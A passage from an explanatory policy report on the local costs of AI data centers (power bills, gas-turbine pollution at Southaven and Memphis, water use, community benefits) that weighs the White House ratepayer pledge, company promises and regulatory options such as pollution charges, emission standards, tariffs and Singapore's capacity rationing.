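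That guarantee is broader than the specific commitments. Suppose a data center pays for every power line it needs, but its demand raises the wholesale price of electricity by $2 per megawatt-hour. If 500,000 households in the region each use 10 megawatt-hours a year, together they would pay an extra $10 million a year. New power plants could prevent the increase, but only if they open by the time the data center does.

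The pledge has no penalty for breaking it and names nobody to check compliance. Skeptics, including The Wall Street Journal, also pointed out that tech companies don't set power prices. The administration responded by recruiting the people and companies that influence those prices. By July, 23 governors and at least 187 companies had signed, according to ABC News' *Trump expands a voluntary pledge to protect consumers from high utility bills* (2026). All the governors were Republicans, and Guillén reports in *Trump expands data center power price pledge* (2026) that Democratic governors said the White House hadn't contacted them.

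The White House's *Ratepayer Protection Pledge* page listed more than 300 signatories by late November. They include QTS and Compass, which planned the Digital Gateway in Virginia, and Beale Infrastructure, which is building Project Blue in Tucson. The pledge would have done little for the opponents of those projects, who objected largely to noise, water use and damage to a historic landscape.

The White House says the pledge protects 263 million Americans, but that is the number of people it covers, not the number who have saved money. The evidence of results in the administration's *President Trump’s Ratepayer Protection Pledge Secures American AI Dominance, Protects Consumers* (2026) includes agreements that the Michigan utility DTE Energy made with Google and Oracle, which the administration says are projected to save customers billions of dollars. An audit would have to compare actual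 bills with an estimate of what people would have paid without the data centers. Nobody appears to have published an independent audit of this pledge or of Microsoft's promises.

Some of the benefits might have come without the pledge, since tech companies had already announced plans to supply their own power, Inside Climate News reports.

### What the other companies promise

Google says it pays for all the electricity its data centers use and contributes to the cost of shared grid infrastructure. Amazon said in spring 2026 that it would cool data centers in Mississippi with recycled water, and it has pledged money for public water systems in Louisiana. OpenAI has promised to benefit local communities and use less water. All three companies and Meta have signed the White House pledge.

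Anthropic isn't on the list of signatories, but it has separately promised to cover the electricity price increases that its purpose-built data centers cause.

These are the main promises by subject:

| | Promise | Can outsiders measure it? | Who checks it? | What follows a breach? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity bills | White House signatories, Microsoft and Anthropic will prevent or cover increases | Only by estimating bills without the data center | State regulators, in part | No penalty in the pledges |
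| Grid costs | White House signatories will pay for the upgrades they need | Largely, if utilities publish the costs | State regulators, in part | No penalty in the pledge |
| Water | Microsoft will use 40% less per unit of computing and replenish more than it withdraws | Yes, given a starting year and local figures | No outside checker named | No penalty named |
| Air pollution | SpaceXAI will put exhaust controls on all its mobile turbines | Yes, but there is no deadline | No outside checker named | No penalty named |
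| Noise | SpaceXAI will pay for sound walls, silencers and quieter turbines | Not without a decibel limit | No outside checker named | No penalty named |
| Jobs | White House signatories and Microsoft will hire or train local people | Not without a target number | No outside checker named | No penalty named |
| Disclosure | Microsoft will publish water use by region | Yes | Anyone who reads the reports | No penalty named |

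SpaceXAI, which now calls itself SpaceXSI on its website, is the only company in the table that has made a specific promise about exhaust. It made the promise after the NAACP sued over its turbines. The main control it promises to install is selective catalytic reduction, which most of those turbines lacked.

The other companies may say little about exhaust because utilities run most of the power plants that supply them. Companies that generate power on site have less of an excuse. They could promise to install exhaust controls on each turbine before starting it, and to publish its measured emissions.

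### When a company brings its own power

SpaceXAI signed the White House pledge while it was running gas turbines at Southaven without air permits. The turbines fit the first commitment well, because the company supplied its own power instead of waiting for the grid, but they also created the NO2 hotspot over Southaven and Memphis. A company can therefore keep its promise on bills while adding to the pollution its neighbors breathe.

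Companies could meet the pledge without gas by buying power from a new solar farm or nuclear plant, and the law firm Perkins Coie expects signatories to pursue long-term power contracts as well as their own generation. But portable gas turbines are often the fastest choice, and the pledge doesn't limit their exhaust.

When the administration expanded the pledge in July, the Environmental Protection Agency also issued guidance that its Acid Rain Program doesn't apply to power plants with no connection to the public grid, according to tEDmag's *Trump administration expands Ratepayer Protection Pledge*. The program requires power plants to monitor their emissions continuously. Other rules may still require monitoring at off-grid plants, but people living nearby could have less information about their emissions.

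Keeping the promise to share backup generators could also add to local pollution. If a 300-megawatt data center ran diesel generators without exhaust controls for 40 hours a year, they would emit nearly half as much NOx as SpaceXAI's 41 permanent turbines could emit in a year. Preventing a blackout may be worth that pollution, since power cuts can also kill people, but cleaner generators or batteries would prevent one with less harm.

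### Memphis's benefits ordinance

Memphis has tried to give the neighbors of SpaceXAI's data centers a share of the tax revenue. The city council approved the plan 11–0 in August 2025 (Dries, 2025, *City Council votes on xAI tax revenue, MATA money, Oak Court OK*). The city's *Ordinance No. 5953* allocates an amount equal to 25% of its property tax revenue from AI facilities to areas of the city within five miles of them.

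The ordinance doesn't guarantee $100 million, though news reports often describe the commitment as a promise of up to that amount. The council has to approve the money each year, and the city's share falls if other public bodies spend on the same areas. Once combined spending reaches $100 million, the council must review whether to continue.

The City of Memphis has said the total could pass $100 million within a decade as the company expands. Mayor Paul Young's first spending plan, presented in July 2026, was for $3.28 million, Tri-State Defender reports. At that amount each year, reaching $100 million would take about 30 years. For the city's share alone to reach $100 million within a decade, its tax revenue from AI property would have to average about $40 million a year, three times the amount behind the first plan. Revenue from Colossus 2 will help, since the first plan covers only the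 area around Colossus 1.

The largest item in the plan is $1.4 million for home repairs, which residents chose as a priority in a survey. Homeowners could borrow up to $30,000 without interest and owe nothing after five years if they stay. If every borrower took the maximum, the money would pay for repairs to about 47 of the area's 11,000 homes. Another $100,000 would pay for environmental testing and reporting, which could help fill the gap in air monitoring if the city spends it on NO2 monitors.

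The ordinance binds the city, not SpaceXAI, and the money comes from taxes the company already owes. Young says the company didn't ask for a tax break, although Memphis often gives large ones. But The Daily Memphian's *Here's what xAI will pay in property taxes* (2025) found the expected bill was far lower than the company's reported investment implied.

People in Southaven get nothing from the ordinance because they live outside Memphis, even though some are much closer to the turbines than most of the people who will benefit.

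### The unfinished water-recycling plant

SpaceXAI's best-known promise to Memphis was a plant that would clean municipal wastewater and use it to cool Colossus 1. The city's drinking water comes from the Memphis Sand Aquifer, and a layer of clay separates the aquifer from polluted groundwater above. Scientists have found six gaps in the clay and suspect 36 more, and heavy pumping near a gap can draw pollution down. Local officials suggested the plant, and the company agreed to build it, according to *XAI sidelines major water reuse project as IPO looms* (Wittenberg and Willson, 2026).

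The company broke ground on the plant in October 2025 and expected to finish it in fall 2026. In March, SpaceX executive Gwynne Shotwell praised the plant at the White House, but work stopped the next month. According to the Tri-State Defender, Elon Musk said the company needed to finish Colossus 2 first.

Cost may have played a part. The head of the city's utility, Doug McGowen, said the company had hoped to build the plant for $80 million, although the utility estimated it would cost $200 million. The company had already spent tens of millions, so it probably intended to build the plant. The remaining cost, which Sarah Houston of the advocacy group Protect Our Aquifer put at $100 million when she spoke to the city council, is less than Anthropic pays SpaceX for three days of computing.

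In June, SpaceXAI's president told Young and McGowen that construction would restart by the end of March 2027. The company would first need a new design team, according to Wastewater Digest's *xAI commits to restarting Memphis wastewater recycling project in 2027*. Johnson (2026) reports in *Public Urges Written Confirmation on Wastewater Treatment Facility* that residents asked for the commitment in writing. The company followed with a letter in September, and on November 20 city officials confirmed that work would resume in January, according to The Daily Memphian's *After delays, officials confirm construction of SpaceXSI’s wastewater-treatment plant will resume*.

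The restart date still holds, but SpaceXAI has missed its original completion date. If the remaining work takes six months, as the first schedule implied, the plant can't open before summer 2027.

SpaceXAI would still use drinking water even if the plant were finished, because Colossus 2 won't be connected to it. The company has requested up to 3.7 million gallons of drinking water a day for the two sites. The plant could treat 13 million gallons a day, so most of the possible savings in drinking water depend on other customers, such as the Tennessee Valley Authority's nearby gas plant.

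### Promises that someone can enforce

Under its land deal with the company, Memphis's only legal remedy was to buy back the site if the company didn't make enough progress, and the city lost that option once construction began. The city attorney told the council that Memphis was relying on "goodwill and corporate partnership," Scientific American reports.

A community benefits agreement can offer more protection if it is a contract between the developer and a city or residents' group, which can then sue if the developer doesn't deliver. But the contract has to make delay more expensive than delivering on time. Suppose Memphis could fine SpaceXAI $10,000 for each day it stopped work on the plant. A nine-month pause would cost the company about $2.7 million in fines. At a 7% cost of capital, putting off $100 million of spending for that long would save it about $5.3 million, so it would still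 gain by waiting. If the company had instead deposited the full cost of construction in advance, the city could have used the money to finish the plant itself.

Who can enforce a promise also matters. SpaceXAI's commitment to remove its temporary turbines from Southaven is part of a legal order, so it is stronger than the promise to build the water plant. But the order is between the company and Mississippi's regulator, which used it to let 13 turbines stay past their original 12-month limit. If residents had their own contract with SpaceXAI, the company would have needed their consent to change the deadline.

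## Which rules could make operators bear the costs?

A contract or a legal order binds one company, while a general rule would also bind operators that never promised anything. Each kind of rule addresses only part of the harm, however. The table compares the main options on four criteria. Its entries are rough judgments because few of these rules have been in force long enough for anyone to measure their effects.

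| | Harm it reaches | Does it help people across a state line? | How soon it acts | Cost to run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pollution charge | Illness, and warming if it includes carbon | Yes, if it counts damage everywhere | Years, because it needs a new law | High |
| Emission standards | Exhaust from equipment on site | Yes | At once for new equipment, slowly for old | Moderate |
| Setbacks and noise limits | Noise, mainly | Rarely | Months, for new sites | Low |
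| Health and cumulative reviews | Local exposure to exhaust and noise | Only if the review looks that far | Months, for new sites | Moderate |
| Large-load tariffs | Other customers' bills | Only within the utility's territory | About a year | Low |
| Clean-supply duties | Exhaust from power plants | Partly | Years | Moderate |
| Conditions on tax breaks | Whatever the state chooses | If the state chooses | When a company applies | Low |

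### A charge for pollution

The most direct remedy for an externality is to charge for it. Han and colleagues project a health cost of $20.9 billion in 2028 if data centers use 580 terawatt-hours of electricity. To recover that, a government would have to charge

$20.9 billion ÷ 580 million megawatt-hours = $36 per megawatt-hour

A data center that draws one megawatt all year uses 8,760 megawatt-hours, so its operator would pay about $316,000 a year. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that follows the chip industry, estimates that an AI cloud earns $10 million to $12 million a year from the same megawatt. The charge would take about 3% of that revenue. Modo Energy, which analyzes power markets, found revenue of $9.7 million to $25 million in contracts that companies have disclosed.

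The rate hardly depends on how fast data centers grow, since the low-growth projection also gives $36 per megawatt-hour. It depends much more on the health model, and Muller's estimates imply a range of $18 to $43. Adding Muller's estimate of climate damage, about $80 per megawatt-hour, to the $36 would bring the total to roughly $1 million a year per megawatt, or 8 to 10% of revenue based on SemiAnalysis's figures.

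Much of this revenue goes to pay for the chips, so profit is smaller. But some companies already pay a premium about as large as the health charge to get power sooner. Modo Energy uses an illustrative price of $125 per megawatt-hour for power from on-site gas engines, while Han and colleagues assume about $86 for ordinary electricity. The $39 difference is slightly more than the health charge.

A charge that companies can afford this easily probably wouldn't slow the industry's growth much. It could still change where they build and what equipment they use, but not if everyone pays the same rate. Suppose a company is choosing between two sites:

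| Per megawatt-hour | Site A | Site B |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity price | $75 | $65 |
| Health damage | $10 | $70 |
| Company's cost with a flat $36 charge | $111 | $101 |
| Company's cost if it pays for the damage | $85 | $135 |

With the flat charge, the company still picks Site B, which does seven times as much damage as Site A. The charge is $26 too high for Site A and $34 too low for Site B. A carbon price wouldn't reliably correct this, because Han and colleagues found only a weak correlation (0.34) between carbon emissions and health damage across 14 US grid regions.

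A more accurate charge costs more to administer. For grid power, the government would have to estimate damage by region and perhaps by hour, and companies would contest models whose estimates differ by a factor of two. Charging for emissions from on-site turbines is simpler, because a meter in the exhaust stack can record the NOx. Over 30 years, selective catalytic reduction (SCR) on new turbines at Southaven would cost less than the damage it prevents, so an owner who had to pay for that damage would save money by installing it.

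The Clean Air Act already charges large polluters by the ton, but the fees are meant to fund the permit system. The federal benchmark for these fees is $25 a ton in 1989 dollars, or about $65 today. Under the lower emissions estimate for Southaven, the damage is about $23,000 per ton of NOx, so a $65 fee would cover less than 0.3% of it.

A national charge would work better than separate state ones. Only 18% of the deaths that Qiang and colleagues attribute to the Southaven turbines occur in Mississippi, so if the state counted only the harm to its own residents, it would set the charge at less than a fifth of the damage.

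### Limits on turbines and generators

Emission standards avoid arguments about the dollar value of a death by telling the owner how clean the exhaust must be. EPA's *New Source Performance Standards for Stationary Combustion Turbines* (2026) sets these NOx limits for new turbines burning natural gas, in parts per million:

| Fuel burned at full power, million BTU an hour | Runs above 45% of capacity over a year | Runs less |
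|---|---|---|
| Over 850 | 5 | 9 or 25, depending on efficiency |
| Over 50, up to 850 | 15 | 25 |
| 50 or less | 25 | 25 |
| Temporary, up to 850 | 25 | 25 |

Only the strictest federal limit, the limit of 5, is based on the use of SCR, and it applies only to turbines in the top size class, which starts at very roughly 90 megawatts. The temporary turbines at Southaven average about 26 megawatts. A developer can therefore avoid the strictest limit by building a gigawatt plant out of dozens of smaller turbines. The limit for temporary turbines is about 12 times what the mobile turbines with SCR in Roseville, California, emit.

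The rule does close one loophole. A turbine that stays for more than 24 months loses its temporary status for the whole period, and an owner can't keep the status by swapping in another temporary turbine. But for the first five years the owner can rely on a manufacturer's certificate instead of testing the exhaust, and after that the turbine needs only one test every five years.

EPA expects the rule to cut the country's NOx emissions by at most 296 tons a year by 2032, about a seventh of the lower estimate for Southaven alone. It also expects the rule to save industry up to $87 million over eight years. In Clean Air Task Force's *EPA’s final rule falls short of proposed limits on air pollution* (2026), an attorney at an environmental group called the rule "far weaker than what was proposed in 2024."

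These are minimum standards. An air permit for a major source can include stricter requirements, so the legal status of a trailer-mounted turbine is very important.

The rules for backup generators have a similar gap. Federal rules let large emergency diesel generators meet an older standard, Tier 2, which allows 6.4 kilograms of NOx and unburned fuel per megawatt-hour. Tier 4 allows 0.67 kilograms of NOx. Testing usually takes 10 to 20 hours a year, according to Han and colleagues. If a 300-megawatt site ran all its generators at full power for 15 hours, they could emit up to 29 metric tons of NOx and unburned fuel under Tier 2, or 3 tons of NOx under Tier 4. The actual reduction would be smaller, because many tests are short and Tier 4 exhaust treatment works poorly until it gets hot.

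Tier 4 generators also cost more and are more complicated to run. Since backup generators account for only about 8% of the health cost that Han and colleagues project, a government might reasonably start with the generators that run most. Under certain conditions, EPA lets data centers use emergency generators for up to 50 hours a year to support the grid. Limiting that permission to Tier 4 generators would target the hours when many generators in one area run together.

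Batteries can cover short power cuts without exhaust. EESI reports that developers of large data centers in Minnesota and Oregon plan to add a lot of solar power and battery storage. At an assumed $200 per kilowatt-hour, four hours of storage for 300 megawatts would cost $240 million, about a month's revenue at SemiAnalysis's lower figure. Two days of storage would cost $2.9 billion. A rule could require batteries for the first few hours of an outage and leave diesel for long emergencies, although operators would still have to test the diesel generators.

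### The plan to treat turbines as mobile

EPA's January rule excludes a portable turbine from the stationary standards if it meets the definition of a "nonroad engine," the legal category for equipment such as construction machinery, and is certified to meet emission standards for mobile sources. The law firm Clark Hill points out that the current definition doesn't identify turbines as nonroad engines, so EPA would need to adopt another rule before anyone could use the exclusion.

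By September 2026 the EPA was working on a proposal, according to John Walke of the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, who cited senior agency officials in Axios' *Trump moves to ease environmental rules for data centers* (2026). The Environmental Defense Fund's *Coming Soon* warns that the proposal will weaken pollution limits for data center turbines.

The change would take qualifying turbines out of New Source Review. Frantz Ward's *EPA Moving to Regulate Data Center Turbines as “Mobile Sources”* (2026) explains that their owners could then avoid the requirement to use the best available control technology. In October, Judge Brown held that the Southaven turbines aren't mobile under the rules Mississippi has adopted. A new federal definition might change that answer for turbines that arrive later.

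A good argument for regulating portable turbines nationally is that a regulator who considers only a turbine's short stay at one site may never require SCR. If manufacturers had to meet a limit of 2 or 3 parts per million before selling a turbine, people near every site where it was later used would benefit. EPA could certify each model once, without waiting for dozens of local permits.

But that argument holds only if the limit is strict. At 25 parts per million, mobile status would remove the local review without making the turbines any cleaner than the temporary standard already does. Certifying turbines one at a time also doesn't account for the combined effect of 68 in one place. Axios reports that EPA has acknowledged this concern.

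### Distance, noise and cumulative pollution

In 2024, Fairfax County, Virginia, changed its zoning ordinance to keep new data center buildings at least 200 feet from neighboring residential property lines. Outdoor equipment must be 300 feet away unless the building stands in between, and developers must submit noise studies. The distances are easy to check on a site plan, but there don't appear to be any published measurements of whether neighbors sleep better because of the rule.

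A 200-foot setback should help somewhat with noise. On flat, open ground, the sound would be 6 decibels lower at 200 feet than at 100, and another 20 decibels lower at 2,000 feet. The setback won't do much about turbine exhaust, because the increase in NO2 near Southaven fell by half over about 4 kilometers, or 13,000 feet.

A limit on the sound reaching people's homes is better than a minimum distance alone, because hills and warm air can carry noise farther. The limit should cover low frequencies separately and apply at night, after the data center opens. A developer could then choose between using more land and installing quieter fans.

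Before officials approve a project, a health impact assessment identifies who the project is likely to make ill and what would reduce the harm. EPA's COBRA model can give a quick first estimate, but Han and colleagues warn against using their own results to support or oppose any particular project, because a decision about one site needs more detailed modeling. An assessment has little effect if the officials who receive it can't refuse the project or require cleaner equipment.

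Permits can fail to account for the combined pollution from neighboring plants. In Texas, the power company VoltaGrid obtained a permit that limits NOx to 49.97 tons a year, just below the area's 50-ton threshold for a major source. Axios reports that environmental groups have threatened to sue, alleging that companies split or limit projects to avoid stricter review. A cap just below the threshold can be lawful, and it does restrict what the plant emits. But three separately owned plants with the same cap could emit almost 150 tons a year within a few miles of one another, and each could still count as a minor source.

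Regulators can count pieces of equipment together when they have a common owner, stand close to each other and work as one operation. New Jersey's 2020 environmental justice law goes further by requiring the state to consider the pollution people in a low-income or largely minority neighborhood already face before it permits certain facilities there. The state generally has to refuse a new facility that would leave them worse off than people elsewhere, unless the facility serves a compelling public interest there. These facilities include major sources of air pollution, but a data center that keeps its generators' emissions below the threshold for a major source may avoid this review too.

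### Who pays for the power lines

Large-load tariffs are special electricity rates for customers that need very large amounts of power. They are meant to keep other customers from paying for power lines that a utility builds for a data center that never opens. In July 2025, Ohio regulators approved one for the utility AEP Ohio. New data centers above 25 megawatts must pay for at least 85% of the capacity they reserve, even if they use less, for up to 12 years, including the time they take to build up to full demand.

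Suppose a developer reserves 300 megawatts but uses only 100, and the utility charges $10 a month for each kilowatt of capacity:

| | Capacity billed | Yearly payment |
|---|---|---|
| Paying only for use | 100 megawatts | $12.0 million |
| Paying the 85% minimum | 255 megawatts | $30.6 million |

Otherwise, the utility or its other customers would have to pay the $18.6 million difference. After the tariff took effect, requests for new data center connections in AEP Ohio's territory fell from about 30 gigawatts to 13, which suggests that many of the earlier requests were speculative. With fewer speculative requests to plan for, a utility may build fewer gas plants.

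New Jersey's Data Center Fair Share Act, passed in July 2026, requires data centers to pay for their own energy and grid infrastructure, according to the Network for Public Health Law. In 2024, customers in seven states paid $4.4 billion for data center transmission costs, according to *No Buildout for Billionaires*, a Local Progress policy memo for local officials who want to restrict data centers.

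These rules mainly protect utility customers from higher bills, and they protect health only indirectly. A data center can pay its full utility bill while a coal plant runs more to supply it. An expensive tariff might also make on-site gas turbines more attractive, which would bring the exhaust closer to homes.

Requiring operators to add new clean power can do more for health. Ireland requires new data centers to eventually get 80% of their electricity from new renewable projects, which should reduce power plant pollution. How much the rule helps people downwind of a particular plant depends on where the projects are and when they produce power.

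Rules that make data centers cut demand at peak times can help or harm health, depending on how operators comply. Texas' SB 6 lets the grid operator order large new customers to reduce demand or switch to backup generators when power is running out. If a data center pauses AI training, power plants run less. If it switches from gas-fired grid power to Tier 2 diesel generators, each megawatt-hour could release about 20 times as much NOx. A state could avoid this by counting only paused work, batteries and clean generators toward the required cut.

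### Conditions on tax breaks

States that give data centers tax exemptions can require something in return. Virginia's exemption is worth nearly $2 billion a year, or about $43 for each megawatt-hour the state's data centers used in 2025, as much as Muller's highest air pollution estimate. Virginia could keep the exemption but limit it to companies that install Tier 4 generators and publish how much diesel they burn at each site.

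Companies apply for tax breaks voluntarily, so conditions attached to them are easier to defend in court than a new pollution limit. The state can also enforce those conditions simply, by withdrawing the tax break or demanding the money back.

The conditions on existing exemptions tend to concern investment and jobs, and the environmental ones can be weak. Illinois's 2019 exemption required a data center to become carbon neutral or earn a green building certificate within two years. A company could earn the certificate without doing anything about the power plants that supply it. In 2025 Minnesota extended its exemption for equipment and introduced a yearly fee of $2 million to $5 million for large data centers, which goes toward helping low-income households save energy. By comparison, a 300-megawatt site running all year would owe about $95 million if it were charged $36 per megawatt-hour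 for its health damage.

A company can avoid the conditions on a state tax break by declining it, and states may weaken those conditions to compete for data centers. Conditions are therefore most useful where the tax break is worth far more than compliance would cost.

### Faster federal permits

Some states are adding duties for data centers, but the federal government is mostly trying to get the centers built faster. EPA proposed in May 2026 to let developers start some construction before they have an air permit. The proposal covers work that emits nothing, such as cement pads, piping and wiring, according to Inside Climate News' *Trump’s EPA Seeks Looser Construction Rules for Gas Plants*. Sidley's *EPA Proposal Could Reduce New Source Review-Related Delays for Major Construction Projects* (2026) notes that the limits on polluting equipment would stay the same.

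The case for this change is fairly strong, because a cement pad doesn't harm anyone's lungs and delays are expensive for developers. At SemiAnalysis's lower figure, a 300-megawatt data center loses about $250 million in revenue for each month of delay. But a regulator may find it harder to refuse a turbine, or to require a different one, after the company has spent hundreds of millions of dollars on the site.

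Regulators could also offer faster permits in exchange for cleaner equipment. Equipping 29 of Southaven's turbines with selective catalytic reduction (SCR) from the start would have cost $97 million, and a developer might gladly install it to get a permit one month sooner. Faster approval of power lines could help too, by making on-site gas less attractive.

Another EPA proposal is harder to justify. It would end the federal requirement that states notify the public about smaller air permits and let each state decide for itself (Daly, 2026, *EPA proposal could leave the public in the dark*). Ohio's environmental agency, which holds a 30-day comment period for all such permits, supports the proposal because it could adapt the process, according to S&P Global. That may work in states that keep a good process, but many data center generators have these smaller permits, and a notice costs very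 little compared with a month of delay. In Sierra Club's *EPA Proposes Air Pollution Exemption “Deal” for Data Centers* (2026), adviser Jeremy Fisher says the plan "opens the door to silence communities" worried about thousands of diesel generators.

The administration argues that the country needs data centers quickly to stay ahead of China. The Data Center Coalition, an industry group, told Axios that faster building and strong environmental safeguards can go together. Michael Gerrard, who founded Columbia University's climate law center, calls the federal approach "a wholesale bypass of environmental law." The SCR example suggests that the coalition is right in principle, but these proposals would mostly speed up building without requiring cleaner equipment.

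Federal rules can also limit what states may do (preemption). States can generally set stricter standards than EPA's for stationary sources. For new nonroad engines, the Clean Air Act lets only California set its own emission standards, with EPA's approval, and other states may copy them. If EPA classifies portable turbines as nonroad engines, a state could still restrict where and how long they run, but it couldn't set its own exhaust limit for new ones.

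Supporters of national rules say that manufacturers need one standard and that differing state laws would slow AI development. President Trump's December 2025 executive order called for legislation to override many state AI laws, but it directed officials not to propose overriding state laws on data center infrastructure, apart from general permitting reforms. That leaves states in charge of zoning, noise and most electricity rates. The nonroad rule may limit their control over air pollution more than the order does.

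### Rationing by efficiency in Singapore

Singapore limits total data center capacity instead of setting a price. After data centers came to use about 7% of its electricity, the government stopped approving new ones in 2019. It resumed approvals in 2022 through a competition, and a year later it awarded four winners a total of about 80 megawatts. Each data center could use no more than 1.3 units of electricity in total for every unit its computers used. The government also considered the economic benefits of each proposal.

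This gives a government much more influence than a European efficiency label, because an applicant with a poor design gets no power. Officials can also change the rule quickly by raising the standard for each new round. But the measure has the same weakness as Europe's energy grade, because it rewards an efficient building regardless of what fuel the power plant burns or how many people live downwind.

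Singapore also can't control where the demand it turns away goes. During and after the pause, developers built large data centers across the strait in Johor, Malaysia, where the grid burns far more coal than Singapore's. Some would have built there anyway because land and power are cheaper. An American state that rationed capacity would face the same problem, because a developer could build a few miles away, across the state line, as SpaceXAI did when it put the turbines for its Memphis data center in Southaven.
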